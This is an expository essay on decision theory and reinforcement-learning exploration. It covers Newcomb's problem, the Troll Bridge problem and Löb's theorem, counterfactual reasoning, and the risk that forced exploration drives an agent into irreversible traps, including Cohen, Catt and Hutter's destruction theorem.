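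Many versions of Newcomb's problem cause no such trouble. Bell and colleagues note that the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor forecasts the actual action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. With an accurate predictor, a standard learner then finds that one-boxing pays more. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the answer depends on whether the prediction tracks the agent's individual actions or only its policy.

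### What should the trial measure?

A causal decision theorist would say that Garrabrant's agent has learned the right lesson, because the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking the 10 gains it 5 dollars. Randomisation is the standard way to isolate such an effect. If a coin toss determined who pets the kitten in the parasite example, petting would no longer be evidence of infection, and its value would be 1 higher than that of not petting, as in causal evaluation.

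An evidential agent that relies on such trials reaches the same conclusion. According to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision*, evidential and causal decision theory differ over whether the states of the world used in the calculation must be probabilistically or causally independent of the agent's acts. When the predictor can't foresee a random act, the prediction is independent of the act in both senses, so the theories agree. This is why Garrabrant's agent, which reasons evidentially, still ends up defecting against its imitator.

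An evidential theorist can reply that the agent has collected the wrong data. The agent wants to know what to expect when its usual reasoning leads it to take the 5, and the predictor responds to that reasoning. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent becomes an evidential decision theorist if it repeats whichever actions were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Suppose an agent spends half its time usually taking the 5 and the other half usually taking the 10, with ε at 0.01 throughout. The evidential theorist compares averages over the whole period, in which rounds with the 5 pay 104 dollars and rounds with the 10 pay 11. The causal theorist compares rounds within each half, where the 10 pays 5 dollars more.

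The evidential agent ends up richer in this game, but causal theorists don't accept that as proof. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb problems don't vindicate their theory, because the success doesn't generalise. For example, the evidential agent does worse in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, where it pays 100 million dollars even though paying doesn't affect whether a 150 million dollar scandal occurs.

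The agent learns the right policy here from random trials that the researcher can't foresee. If the agent usually pays, it receives the demand only when there is no scandal, so an exploratory refusal saves it 100 million dollars. If it usually refuses, it receives the demand only when there is a scandal, so an exploratory payment costs it another 100 million. Either way, the agent learns to refuse, and then loses 0.6 million on average, whereas an agent that always pays loses 100.2 million. But if the researcher foresees every trial, the agent loses 100 million whenever it pays and 150 million whenever it refuses, so it learns to pay, which is the worse policy. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a predictor that foresees exploration leads the agent to the better policy.

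The two theories disagree less when the game is repeated. If the predictor learns from the agent's past behaviour, taking the 5 now raises the bonus in later rounds, which is an ordinary causal effect. A causal agent that cares about future rounds then has a reason to take the 5 as well. Garrabrant's agent doesn't have this reason, because it considers only the current round. The theories still disagree when there is only one round, in the last round of a series, and when the predictor reads the agent's code instead of watching its behaviour.

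### Exploring with whole policies

If the consequences depend on the policy, the agent could randomise over policies instead of actions. In the blackmail case, it would draw "pay" or "refuse" before any demand could arrive. A researcher who knew which policy it had drawn would respond accordingly, and the agent would observe average losses of 100.2 million under "pay" and 0.6 million under "refuse".

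This works only if the predictor responds to the policy under trial. Suppose the agent in Garrabrant's Newcomb problem usually takes the 10, but in each round draws the policy "take the 5" with probability 0.005. If the predictor knows this probability but not the result of the draw, the bonus is 50 cents and the trial pays 5.50, the same as when the agent explored with single actions.

The agent can get around this by changing the probabilities themselves. If it raises the share of 5s from 0.5% to 1.5% for long enough that the predictor detects the change, its average payoff rises from 10.48 to 11.43 dollars. The predictor doesn't have to foresee individual choices, but the agent has to compare its average payoff under the two policies, since the 10 still pays more in every round. Bell and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a learner estimates expected reward as a function of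 the policy, though they say its practicality remains to be seen.

A predictor that learns from past behaviour needs time to respond. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows how this affects regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance. Ordinary regret compares the learner's rewards with those of the best fixed action, but assumes that the environment would have responded as it did to the learner's actual choices. That assumption is reasonable for the weather, which forecasts don't affect, but not for competitors in a stock market (both examples are from *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, 2018). In Garrabrant's problem, an agent that always takes the 10 has no ordinary regret, because the 5 would have paid less in every round at the prevailing bonus. Its policy regret, which accounts for how the predictor would have responded to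 a different history, is 95 dollars per round.

Arora and colleagues found a remedy that works when the environment responds only to the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of more than m rounds and treats the block's average payoff as a single observation. Suppose the predictor uses the share of 5s in the last 100 rounds, and the agent sticks with each bill for 1,000 rounds. A block of 5s that follows a block of 10s pays about 100 dollars per round, because the bonus takes only 100 rounds to build up. A block of 10s that follows a block of 5s pays about 15 dollars per round, so the agent now sees that the 5 is better.

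Blocks make learning slower, because a block of 1,000 rounds yields one observation. For the standard problem with a fixed set of actions, the guaranteed limit on total regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2), where T is the number of rounds. After a million rounds, ignoring constants, the limit is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

No method works against every environment with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. If that action was the wrong one, the loss is the maximum in every later round. The learner can repeat other actions for as long as it likes without finding out what a different first action would have led to. An employer who never rehires a guard after a theft would be a similar case.

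If the predictor reads the agent's code, the agent doesn't have to wait for the predictor to learn, but the predictor must be able to work out which policy the agent will draw. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) applies the two-stage method from *Predictable Exploration*, in which an early version of the agent's market chooses the policy. A predictor that can reproduce this first stage responds to the policy being tried, so the agent learns that one-boxing policies pay well. If the predictor fills the box whenever it expects one-boxing with a probability of at least 95%, the agent learns to one-box just over 95% of the time. With the usual prizes, the occasional two-boxing adds at most 50 dollars per round on average.

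The timing of the first stage remains a problem. If that stage comes too late, the market's prices may already reflect the prediction, and the agent will treat it as fixed. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principle for choosing the moment.

The number of policies is another obstacle. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies, and the agent would have to try each one long enough to measure its value. *Predictable Exploration* suggests restricting the choice to policies that depend on a few key beliefs, such as how likely the other player is to cooperate.

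An agent that already knows how the predictor works can skip the trials. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that calculates the value of each policy directly and chooses the best. In their Newcomb problem, the visible box contains 1 dollar, the other contains 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the predictor has accuracy α. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its expected payoff is

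10 × [p(2α - 1) + (1 - α)] + (1 - p)

This increases with p when 10(2α - 1) is greater than 1, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. It didn't learn this behavior, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. As with a game theorist's trembles, the calculation needs no data about the neglected policies because their values follow from the description of the game.

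## What if the world punishes exploration itself?

The predictor in Garrabrant's Newcomb problem pays the same bonus whether the agent takes a bill by choice or by exploring. In the Troll Bridge problem, the payoff depends on why the agent acts. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as faulty logic or an exploration step. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and an explosion is worth -10.

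An agent gets 10 if it crosses the bridge because crossing is a good idea. But the mathematician Sam Eisenstat found a proof from which several kinds of agent conclude that crossing would destroy the bridge, so they don't cross. Demski presents the result in *Troll Bridge*.

### A proof that the bridge will blow up

The simplest agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA). It looks for proofs of each action's value, takes the action with the highest value it can prove, and stays if it finds nothing better. Like the best-first agent that Slepnev and others studied, it behaves as if it followed the chicken rule, although the rule isn't written into its program.

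The troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that crossing is worth 10, so an agent that relied on such a theory would cross regardless of the facts.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = -10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Given its program, it does so only if PA also proves a better value for crossing, such as 10.
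3. Crossing can't pay both -10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that it proves the value of 10 and that the agent acts on such proofs, so PA proves that the agent does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U is -10.

So if PA proves X, crossing does lead to -10, and X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent finds the proof, also proves that staying yields 0, and stays.

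Demski's version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which a commenter pointed out isn't valid in general. The order of assumptions above avoids the problem because the claim "if PA proves X, then X" no longer depends on either assumption.

Demski objects to the agent's belief about crossing, not to its decision to stay. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that needs a proof of safety will never get one. The agent should therefore be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if walking across a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

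Eisenstat built the original example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* to refute an idea of Garrabrant's. The idea was roughly that if a theory proves "if A, then B" and has no proof of "if A, then not B", or only a much longer one, then B is what would happen if A were true. In Eisenstat's example, the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The proof that crossing is bad is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing yields 10 must be longer than n, because the agent would cross if it found one. So the shorter proof gives the less plausible answer. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a revised version of the idea.

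Eisenstat traces the problem to the inference from "the agent crosses" to "its proof search must have succeeded". This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect to its cause. Causal evaluation avoids such inferences, but Eisenstat writes that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical facts.

### An agent that weighs the odds

An agent that can accept some risk seems better placed to cross the bridge. Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves and probability 0 to whatever its theory refutes. It crosses if P(cross) = 0, stays if P(stay) = 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.

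If the theory is sound, this clause never applies, so the bridge is safe for an agent that chooses to cross. The agent can't be certain that its theory is sound, but it should be able to weigh the risk. If it gives an explosion probability s, crossing is worth

10(1 - s) - 10s = 10 - 20s

which is positive whenever s is below 1/2.

But the agent never makes this calculation. Suppose its theory proves X. The agent is then certain of X, so it values crossing at -10 and staying at 0. If it crosses anyway, the reason can't be that crossing looked better, so the P(cross) = 0 clause must have applied. The troll then blows up the bridge and U is -10. As before, a proof of X would make X true, so the theory proves X by Löb's theorem. The agent becomes certain of X and stays.

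Now suppose the payoff for an explosion is only -0.000001. Crossing is worth 10(1 - s) - 0.000001s, so it is better than staying unless the chance of a safe crossing is below about one in ten million. An agent that weighed the odds would cross even if it strongly doubted its own theory. Yet the proof still works, because it requires only that an explosion be worse than staying. The agent therefore values crossing at exactly -0.000001, so it stays and gives up 10.

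This agent may still be 99% sure that its theory is sound. It is certain only that the theory would be unsound *if the agent crossed*. The value of crossing is mismatched, like the -90 in the cosmic-ray case. A harmless reason for going right could correct the value in that case, but here the only harmless reason for crossing is that crossing looks better, and the proof rules that out.

Small changes to the program don't help much. If the agent crosses when the two values are equal, Demski has the troll also punish crossings that result from ties, and the proof works again. The agent only has to find and accept this one fairly short proof, not know every logical truth.

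### Stopping after thousands of safe crossings

Demski's troll also punishes an agent for exploring, because the agent is then crossing the bridge for some reason other than that crossing is a good idea. Without that punishment, exploring could show the agent that the bridge holds.

Suppose the agent plays many rounds and explores in 1% of them by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. If it chooses to cross in all the others, it gets 10 in 99% of rounds and -10 in 0.5%, for an average of 9.85. In 10,000 rounds, it crosses safely about 9,900 times and sees about 50 explosions, all during exploration.

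The proof works for any single round. Suppose the theory proves X for that round. The agent then prefers to stay, so it crosses only if it is exploring or if P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so X is true, and by Löb's theorem the theory proves X.

Demski argues that an agent using a logical inductor may cross for a long time, collecting 10 almost every round, then find the proof and stop. The 9,900 safe crossings don't prevent this, because the agent gives the proved sentence probability 1. From then on, it crosses only when it explores, so every crossing ends in an explosion, which is consistent with the proof, and its average falls to -0.05.

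Choosing a policy at an early stage of the market, as in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, only delays this. The early stage also gets more computing time each round, so it eventually finds the proof. The post only sketches the argument for logical inductors, and Demski had not checked it in detail. The result depends on how firmly the market accepts a sentence once someone has proved it.

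### Why an ordinary learner is different

A typical reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, but a troll that punishes exploration can still keep it off the bridge. Suppose the learner keeps a running average of the reward for each action and explores at the same rate. If its estimates start at -1 for crossing and 0 for staying, it only ever crosses when it explores, and it gets -10 each time.

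If the estimate for crossing starts at 1 instead, the learner crosses by choice from the beginning. About 199 times out of 200, its first crossing is safe and raises the estimate to 10. Later explosions lower the average only to about 9.9, so it keeps crossing. One learner in 200 is exploring when it first crosses, gets -10 and is then stuck on the near side.

Both habits are ratifiable in the sense used by Bell and colleagues, because crossing is best for a learner that crosses by choice, and staying is best for a learner that would cross only by exploring.

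The ordinary learner therefore fails because of its starting estimates or bad luck, whereas the logical agents fail regardless of their starting beliefs. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski requires a genuine Troll Bridge problem to make crossing impossible for the agent whatever its starting beliefs, while leaving the impression that the agent could simply cross and be fine.

A harsher troll could stop every ordinary learner by also blowing up the bridge under anyone without a record of successful crossings, so that nobody could make a first one. But a learner would then be right to stay off the bridge, since crossing really would fail every time. Demski compares this to keeping one's hand out of a fire.

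### Is the problem unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is unfair because a similar troll could defeat almost any method of learning. If a learner deliberately overestimates the value of actions it hasn't tried, the troll can punish crossings caused by the overestimate. If a learner adds a bonus to an action for the information it might provide, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. Even people might learn to avoid the bridge if the troll punished them for crossing just to see what happens.

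The post's author at first thought Thompson sampling was safe, because it has no separate exploration clause for the troll to detect. A commenter objected that Thompson sampling still randomises, and the author agreed that a troll could punish any crossing the agent didn't rank as its best action.

The broader argument is that no one should expect an agent to do well in an environment that changes the result whenever the agent runs a randomised trial.

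This is a good defence of the ordinary learner that starts with a low estimate, but it doesn't explain why the probabilistic agent refuses to cross. That agent already knows the troll's rule and its own program, so it has nothing to find out by experiment, and the troll would let it cross if it did so by choice. The inductor that has crossed 9,900 times has also learned what it needed to, but then abandons that knowledge because of a proof.

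In replies to comments, Demski describes the problem as a test of theories of counterfactuals, and acknowledges that passing it may be too much to require of any theory. Demski doesn't claim that real agents are likely to meet such trolls.

### Is the agent right to stay?

Some readers thought the agent's reasoning made sense. As one roughly put it, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe. It has then proved its own theory consistent, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge will blow up.

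Demski agreed that this isn't obviously mad, but compared it to a mistake a chess player might make. The player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but then reasons that only poor players do that, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice would fail. The player should judge the move by what it leads to before drawing conclusions about who would make it.

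When questioned, Demski partly conceded the point, agreeing that a player with independent evidence that a move is usually a blunder should expect further blunders after it. The reasoning goes wrong only when it is circular, with the player judging the move bad because bad play would follow, and expecting bad play because the move looks bad.

Demski was willing to consider that the purely logical agent might be reasoning soundly. It never takes a risk and can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it has a reason to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it can take a calculated risk.

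Another commenter said that an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But on this view, the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross.

This is close to the dispute over the parasite and the kitten. Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard example of the same kind, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The parasite and the lesion affect behaviour whatever the agent decides, whereas in Troll Bridge the agent's own refusal to cross creates the correlation. Crossing is a sign of faulty logic only because an agent with sound logic stays, and it stays only because crossing is a sign of faulty logic. If it crossed by choice, crossing would no longer be a bad sign. Demski, who has defended evidential reasoning against other objections, admits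 that those defences don't work here.

### With the chicken rule and without it

All the logical agents that refuse to cross use a version of the chicken rule, either written into the program or implied by it. Demski sees a dilemma here, because removing the rule brings back spurious proofs, but keeping it means there is always a bad reason for which the agent could cross, and the troll's proof works.

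*Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022) explains the dilemma in terms of whether an agent would obey a proof that it will take some action. If it always would, spurious proofs can make it do anything, but if it would sometimes defy such a proof, a troll can punish it for that disposition.

Demski doesn't recommend dropping the rule, since spurious proofs are a much more common problem than trolls. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggested that an agent might follow the rule in general but decide not to use it at the bridge. This is hard to arrange because an agent that gives up the rule in some situation also loses its protection against spurious proofs there.

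### Looser logic

Both of the remaining proposals attack the claim that a proof of X would make X true. One is to have the agent accept proofs less firmly. If an agent would still give a safe crossing some probability d after finding a proof of X, it would value crossing at

10d - 10(1 - d) = 20d - 10

and would cross by choice if d were above 1/2. The troll would then leave the bridge alone and X would be false, so Löb's theorem would not apply and the proof of X would never appear. If an explosion cost only 0.000001, a d of slightly more than one in ten million would be enough.

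Doubt about proofs helps only if it affects which action the agent prefers. A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* asked whether it would help if the agent, being fallible, followed a proof about its action only 99.9% of the time. The author replied that this can block the proof. But if the troll treats a slip as a bad reason for crossing, as it does exploration, the agent still gets -10 whenever it slips and crosses, and the proof works again.

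Löb's theorem also fails if "the theory proves A" becomes "the agent gives A a probability of at least 0.95", as Eisenstat pointed out. The theorem needs the rule that if the agent accepts both A and "if A, then B", it accepts B. With a threshold of 0.95, A and "if A, then B" can both have probability 0.95 while B has only 0.90. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with a related observation, that Löb's theorem doesn't prevent agents who reason probabilistically from trusting their future selves. However, using probabilities is not enough to cross the bridge, because Demski's probabilistic agent still gives every proved sentence probability 1.

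A modified logical inductor can provide the necessary doubt. In the standard version, once someone has proved a sentence, traders can buy unlimited shares in it without risk. After a proof of X, their purchases would therefore outweigh any bets on a safe crossing. The modified version limits how many shares each trader can buy according to its wealth. A rich enough trader can then keep crossing attractive even after a proof of X, so the agent would cross anyway and the proof never appears. This trader is like the one that kept the agent away from the 10 dollar bill, except that it makes money because its bets come true. The designer has to give it a fortune at the start, and the argument that it probably won't go broke relies on an unproved claim about gambling.

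Demski finds looser logic unprincipled. An agent that prices a proved sentence at 95 cents offers other traders a certain profit of 5 cents a share. By every ordinary standard for good beliefs, the agent should raise the price to a dollar, but the higher price could make it refuse to cross. Demski knows of no standard that would justify keeping the price low.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues for changing the logic for a different reason. It shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form certain sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two replacements that avoid this problem and still give a reasonable account of human-like belief.

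### Counterfactuals that a proof can't settle

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, lets the agent accept proofs fully. The agent keeps its counterfactual value for crossing separate from its conditional value and chooses by the counterfactual one.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual value for crossing is 10 and its theory proves X. The conditional value is then -10, but the counterfactual value can stay at 10 because the agent doesn't calculate it from the conditional one. The agent therefore crosses, and the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof of X would thus make X false, so the argument through Löb's theorem fails. Without a proof of X, the conditional value can also be 10.

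The two values differ only in a hypothetical situation that never occurs. This matters to Demski because of a separate argument that an agent whose counterfactual and conditional values actually differ will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A new troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't reason evidentially, while evidential agents refuse to cross anyway. Since no agent would get across, staying would no longer be a mistake.

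The agent still needs a way to learn its counterfactual values. Demski's basic requirement is that the counterfactual for any action the agent takes match what happens. An agent that keeps crossing safely can therefore learn that crossing is worth 10. But the requirement doesn't constrain the counterfactuals for actions the agent doesn't take.

Demski shows the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb problem in which the boxes contain 1 and 10 dollars. Suppose the agent mostly believes that taking both boxes always pays 1 dollar more than taking one. When it takes one box and gets 10 dollars, it concludes that taking both would have paid 11 dollars. A trader who correctly predicts that taking both boxes pays only 1 dollar loses money, because the market settles bets on the untaken action according to the agent's prevailing belief.

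Refunding bets on actions the agent doesn't take would protect this trader. But if conditional bets are built from ordinary shares, as in a logical inductor, the troll's proof works again. Once the theory proves X, a share in "the agent crosses and gets 10" is worthless, so the probability of getting 10 given that the agent crosses falls to 0.

Demski therefore suggests a new kind of refundable bet whose price doesn't have to follow such proofs. This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even for actions with positive probability, whereas Popper functions give it up only for actions with probability zero. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could cross because the bet's price made crossing look good, so the troll's proof would fail. Demski had not worked out how to construct such bets.

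## What does forced exploration cost when some actions cannot be undone?

Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 actions, one of them would destroy it, and neither the agent nor its designer knows which. If ε is 0.01 and the agent explores all actions equally, it takes the fatal one with a probability of one in a million at each step. The chance that it does so within a million steps is

1 - (1 - 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 - 1/e ≈ 0.63

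or 63%. An agent that acts ten times a second completes a million steps in less than 28 hours. After five million steps, the chance is over 99%.

A smaller ε delays the fatal action, but it slows learning by the same factor. To limit the risk to 1% over a billion steps, the agent must take the fatal action with a probability of no more than about one in 100 billion per step. It explores every neglected action at that rate, so over the same billion steps it has only a 1% chance of trying a particular harmless one, even if that action is far better than its usual choice. One try is rarely enough when outcomes vary. An agent that takes each neglected action 100 times on average, as it might to measure a success rate, has a chance of about e^-100, or 4 in 10^44, of never taking the fatal one.

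Exploration reduces reward even when every action is harmless. The learner with two bills and ε at 0.1 loses 25 cents per round after it has learned what both are worth, or 250,000 dollars over a million rounds. Letting ε fall removes almost all of this loss. With an ε of 1/n in round n, the total is about 36 dollars, but a falling ε doesn't solve the problem of the fatal action.

### Two ways for epsilon to fall

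The fatal action leads into a trap, a state with permanently low value from which no later action recovers. Let ε_t be the probability that the agent takes this action at step t, independently of what it does at other steps. Its chance of surviving n steps is then

(1 - ε_1)(1 - ε_2) ... (1 - ε_n) ≤ e^-(ε_1 + ε_2 + ... + ε_n)

If the probabilities add up to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the agent eventually takes the fatal action. If they add up to a finite number and none of them is 1, the agent has a positive chance of never taking it. But the same sum is the expected number of times the agent tries any other action it explores at the same rate. If the sum is finite, the agent eventually stops trying that action and loses Q-learning's guarantee, which requires unlimited tries.

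Suppose ε_t is 1/t, starting from step 2. The chance of surviving n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × (n - 1)/n = 1/n

so only one agent in 1,000 survives 1,000 steps. If ε_t is 1/t² instead, the product is (n + 1)/(2n), which never falls below 1/2. Half of these agents never take the fatal action. For the same reason, half of them never try a given harmless action, and the other half try it only about 1.3 times on average.

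Even when the exploration probabilities ε_t sum to infinity, the sum can grow so slowly that the danger is remote. If ε_t = 0.01/t, an agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance would take about 10^30 steps to fall to one half. But the guarantee of learning is equally remote, because the agent can expect to try each neglected action only 0.13 times in its first million steps.

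The schedule in *Density Zero Exploration* also has an infinite sum. *Musings on Exploration* objects to all such schedules, arguing that endless exploration guarantees a catastrophe wherever there are traps. Its examples of actions not to explore are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. It adds that the usual model of agents with logical inductors can't represent this danger, because the model scores each round separately, whereas a trap lowers the rewards of all later rounds.

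One commenter replied that such an agent learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. Each agent has some chance of entering a trap while exploring, but few will. The post's author answered that the standard exploration step still recurs forever, so the agent wouldn't explore any less.

### Robots without resets

In most robot-learning experiments, someone or something returns the robot to a starting position after each attempt. Reset-free training skips this step, so a robot that pushes an object out of reach can't continue. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured how often this happens in simulation. In one task, a robot arm had to move an object to target positions on a table. As the experimenters moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% without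 resets and stayed at zero with them.

To test whether the task had simply become harder near the edge, Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf just below the edge, where the arm could still reach the object. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with the object out of reach.

With resets, an agent that has an accident loses only the rest of that episode, but accidents don't become rarer. An agent with a one-in-a-million risk per step and a reset every 1,000 steps still has a 63% chance of at least one accident in its first 1,000 episodes.

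One of the methods in the study plans with a learned model of its surroundings. In a navigation task with a force field too strong to escape from, it often got trapped while exploring. It eventually found a route that crossed the field fast enough to avoid capture, and it never got trapped again. A physical robot that got trapped while exploring would have needed to be rescued before it could go on to find that route.

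Shaik and Venkataraman also tested a safety layer that overrides the robot when the layer predicts an irreversible state. In a harder version of the table task, the layer predicted falls very accurately but couldn't prevent them, because the object was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it. At one of the hardest settings, 95% of runs ended in a fall with or without the layer. Both the task and exploration cause these falls, so the figures show the danger of learning near a trap, not the effect of ε alone.

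A filter that blocks dangerous actions can leave the agent without data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a filter may turn many proposed actions into the same safe one. If a robot proposes speeds of 6, 8 and 10 and the filter cuts all of them to 5, the robot's proposals vary but it always moves at 5. Unless the logs record both the proposed and the executed action, a researcher may believe the system is exploring when it isn't. The textbook also describes a network controller that never tries a backup route because trying it would briefly lose data.

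### What it takes to learn every environment

The trap arithmetic applies to agents that explore at a rate fixed in advance. A cleverer agent might explore only when it has something to learn, but whether this would keep it out of the trap depends on how much it has to learn.

A demanding standard comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after a history h, with all rewards between 0 and 1 and later rewards counting less. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in some large class,

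V*(h) - V(h) → 0

as the history gets longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this difference over time goes to zero. Under the weak version, the agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as it makes them in a shrinking share of steps.

Both versions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now. An agent in an inescapable state with reward 0 therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better there. Lattimore and Hutter describe this as a flaw that seems unavoidable for learning algorithms when mistakes can be permanent.

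They also prove that no deterministic agent with computable discounting can be strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. To approach a value of 1/2, the agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, a long run of "down" after that point would make every later "down" give a reward of 1, and the agent would never find out. Leike stresses that the result covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can make long runs of "down" less and less likely without ever ruling them out, so its expected loss goes to zero while it keeps exploring.

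Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start. Leike describes two worlds where, as in the example from Arora and colleagues, the first action decides all later rewards. In one world, "left" leads to a reward of 1 forever and "right" to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. However the agent chooses its first action, even by tossing a coin, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of these worlds.

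The result is much better if the agent can recover. Leike assumes that switching to the best policy late still recovers most of the value, and proves that, given suitable discounting, if an agent's expected shortfall from V* goes to zero, so does its average regret per step. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a similar assumption, that the agent can get from every state to every other.

### The destruction theorem

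Leike concluded that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal, a formulation he credits to Toby Ord. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore even the traps, because they might contain large rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The theorem applies to any event E, such as the agent's destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable kind of situation in which some computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause E with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise, E becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer cause its own destruction "incapacitated".

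Suppose the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value approaching the maximum of 1. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all environments with computable probabilities, then with probability 1, every event E either happens or becomes inaccessible. When E is the agent's destruction, this means the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

For a plan that takes a single step, the proof runs as follows:

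1. Suppose the agent tries the plan only seven times, although the situation for it keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth try and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes an eighth try, so it can't tell the two environments apart and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, it could get a value of 1 at any of these moments by trying the plan once more. Its actual value stays below 1 by a fixed amount, because the true environment contains no heaven.
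5. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal in all of them.

The same argument works for any other finite number of tries, and induction extends it to longer plans. The agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If one such plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

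A weakly optimal agent has slightly more freedom, because the theorem covers it only if the dangerous situation comes up in a positive share of all steps, not merely infinitely often.

Cohen and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, since past mistakes don't count against it, but is still enough to doom the agent. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would make it possible to fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The child thought flying was unlikely and never tried, but was bothered by the thought of constantly missing a huge opportunity.

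The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent could run before it is destroyed. It also relies on a broad definition of incapacity. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. But an agent might keep adding backups and protection, so that every plan's chance of destroying it shrinks towards zero. Destruction would then be inaccessible under the definition, and the agent would count as incapacitated even though it may have lost nothing of value.

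The theorem also doesn't cover agents that aren't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε at 1/t lacks this guarantee because it can miss opportunities that come up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, though the simpler calculation about traps still applies to it. The theorem may also not apply to an agent whose designer has ruled out most environments in advance, since the proof needs the agent to treat the imaginary heaven as a real possibility.

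### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. It explores when it expects the value of the information to outweigh any losses from exploring, and it has no separate exploration step.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a second action that pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "the second action never starts paying" and 1/4 to "it pays from the start", and spreads the rest over later starting times. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 is worth 0.5. Trying the second action once at the start is then worth

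0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

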